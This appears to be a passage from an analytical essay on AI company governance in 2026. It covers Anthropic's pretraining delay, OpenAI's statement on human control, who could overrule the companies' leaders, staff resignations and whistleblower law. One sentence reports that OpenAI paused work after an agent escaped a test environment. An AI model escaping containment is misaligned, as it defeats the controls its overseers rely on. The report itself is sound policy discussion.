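Google did not have to notify an attorney general or obtain a trust's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic do not have to do either for most changes to their safety policies, so they differ less from Google here than their founding documents suggest. In 2024, about 200 people at Google DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. They did not threaten Google's business, and the contracts continued.

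### The statements of November 2026

On November 30, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each published a statement about how fast to build AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of the risk depends on how carefully companies work. He wrote that stopping AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. But he thought companies should slow down, and wrote that if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely, "we would stop".

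Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted to improve the model's security and its alignment, meaning how well it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some launches. The company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

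Amodei's reasoning fits the running case well. Suppose a delay would reduce the added risk from 0.3% to 0.1%. For a director who counts only living people, releasing the model now is worth −50 units (100 − 150), while releasing it later is worth 50 (100 − 50) minus the loss from waiting. The director should delay if that loss is less than 50 units. If it is greater, the director should not release the model at all.

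Altman and Brockman started from a different idea of benefit. In their statement, they describe OpenAI's core belief as maximizing "human empowerment" and keeping people in control. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control, and they want companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models for a time in September because an agent had escaped from a test environment. But Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

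Critics questioned both how the mission was being interpreted and who was interpreting it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay by Amodei, Karpf (2026) asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Amodei's call for legislation partly answers this, since a law would mean the decision was no longer his. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and would rather pause research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. "The long-term benefit of humanity" could support that longer pause as easily as a six-week one, but Lifland has no formal role at Anthropic.

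### Who could have overruled them?

Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the delay, but did not say in that passage whether "we" meant the board, the founders or the executives. The distinction would matter more for a decision that Amodei might not have made himself.

| Decision | Who could have ordered the company to go faster | Who could have demanded more caution |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | The board | The board, or the LTBT by replacing directors |
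| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI Group's board, if it honestly thought the mission favored resuming | The SSC, if its powers cover training, or the Foundation's board by replacing directors |

Outside investors could not have overruled Amodei, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general votes. A stockholder who sued over the lost revenue would probably fail, because courts defer to a PBC's directors under section 365(b). Anthropic's leaders are therefore unusually free to put caution ahead of profit.

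Nobody outside can easily hold them to it. Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing, but says that at other times it does not. If Amodei had quietly decided against a delay, the trustees might never have known there was a decision to review. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real or just a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that if the delay were a cover for racing ahead, someone would blow the whistle.

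The law offers a little more than that. Anthropic's shares had been trading for 11 days, so investors could sue if a false statement about the delay misled them. California is already suing OpenAI over its public statements about its safeguards. Both kinds of lawsuit can punish a company for describing its conduct falsely, but neither would make it slow down.

### Staff who warn and staff who leave

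Employees can supply some of the missing information. On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports that he had spent three years on pretraining research there and at OpenAI. He accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not have a plan yet.

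Days later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months, so Coxon may not have prompted the call. There was also wider pressure from staff. Constantin counts a July letter from 1,134 employees of AI companies among the earlier calls for shared limits.

David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Robinson's resignation is more informative than most because the person who writes the safety reports knows what they leave out. But "broken" could describe anything from hidden test results to bad managers, so a board could do little with it without specifics.

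Leaving also has a downside for the mission. In the running case, a researcher who resigns over the 0.3% estimate gets a day of press coverage and loses access to the model. The company may replace that researcher with someone less worried, and after enough resignations the board would hear only from people who agree with management. Hubinger endorsed the warning in public and kept his job, which may turn out to be more useful, but staff can do this only at a company that tolerates it.

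### What the law protects

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After press reports in May, OpenAI dropped the terms from new agreements and said it would not enforce them in existing ones. The board had already added an anonymous hotline after the WilmerHale review.

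California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors at least every quarter. This gives researchers a way to reach the board that management does not control, although a model could be on sale for two months before the directors read the report.

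The researchers in the running case would probably qualify for protection under SB 53 if they feared that the model could help someone make a pathogen. A fear of mass unemployment would not qualify, because the law defines a catastrophic risk by deaths, serious injuries or property damage from a single incident. The law also does not protect an employee who posts a warning on social media. Nor does it protect a researcher who reports only that management has misread the mission, because that researcher has not described a danger or a broken law.

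### How much weight should employees' views carry?

Employees know more about the models than anyone else who might interpret the mission. Directors meet a few times a year, attorneys general have to ask for documents, and judges review decisions long after they are made. The researchers who ran the tests are the best available source on whether the added risk is 0.1% or 0.3%. The former OpenAI employees who filed a brief in Musk's case knew what the company had told recruits about the nonprofit.

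Executives and staff also have a great deal of money at stake. Sutskever's holdings in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, according to CTech. Most employees own far less, but a profitable release can still be worth more to them than a year's pay. An employee who supports a release may be right, but has a financial reason to support it either way. One who asks for a delay is arguing against their own financial interest, as Kokotajlo did, which makes the warning more credible, though not necessarily correct.

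A large number of signatures is weaker evidence than it seems. The 747 people at OpenAI signed over a day or so, while watching colleagues sign and fearing that the company would collapse, so they did not reach their views independently. A secret ballot the week before might have given a very different number. At Anthropic, where employees have a class of stock with its own vote on some matters, a formal vote could at least be private.

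Employees also do not represent the people the mission is meant to benefit. Nobody outside the companies chose them, and most are well-paid technical workers in a few rich cities. Their expertise does not determine how much weight to give future people or how to compare cheaper medicine with lost jobs. In the running case, the SSC should hear the researchers' evidence directly and in full, but give their opinion on whether the risk is worth taking about as much weight as anyone else's.
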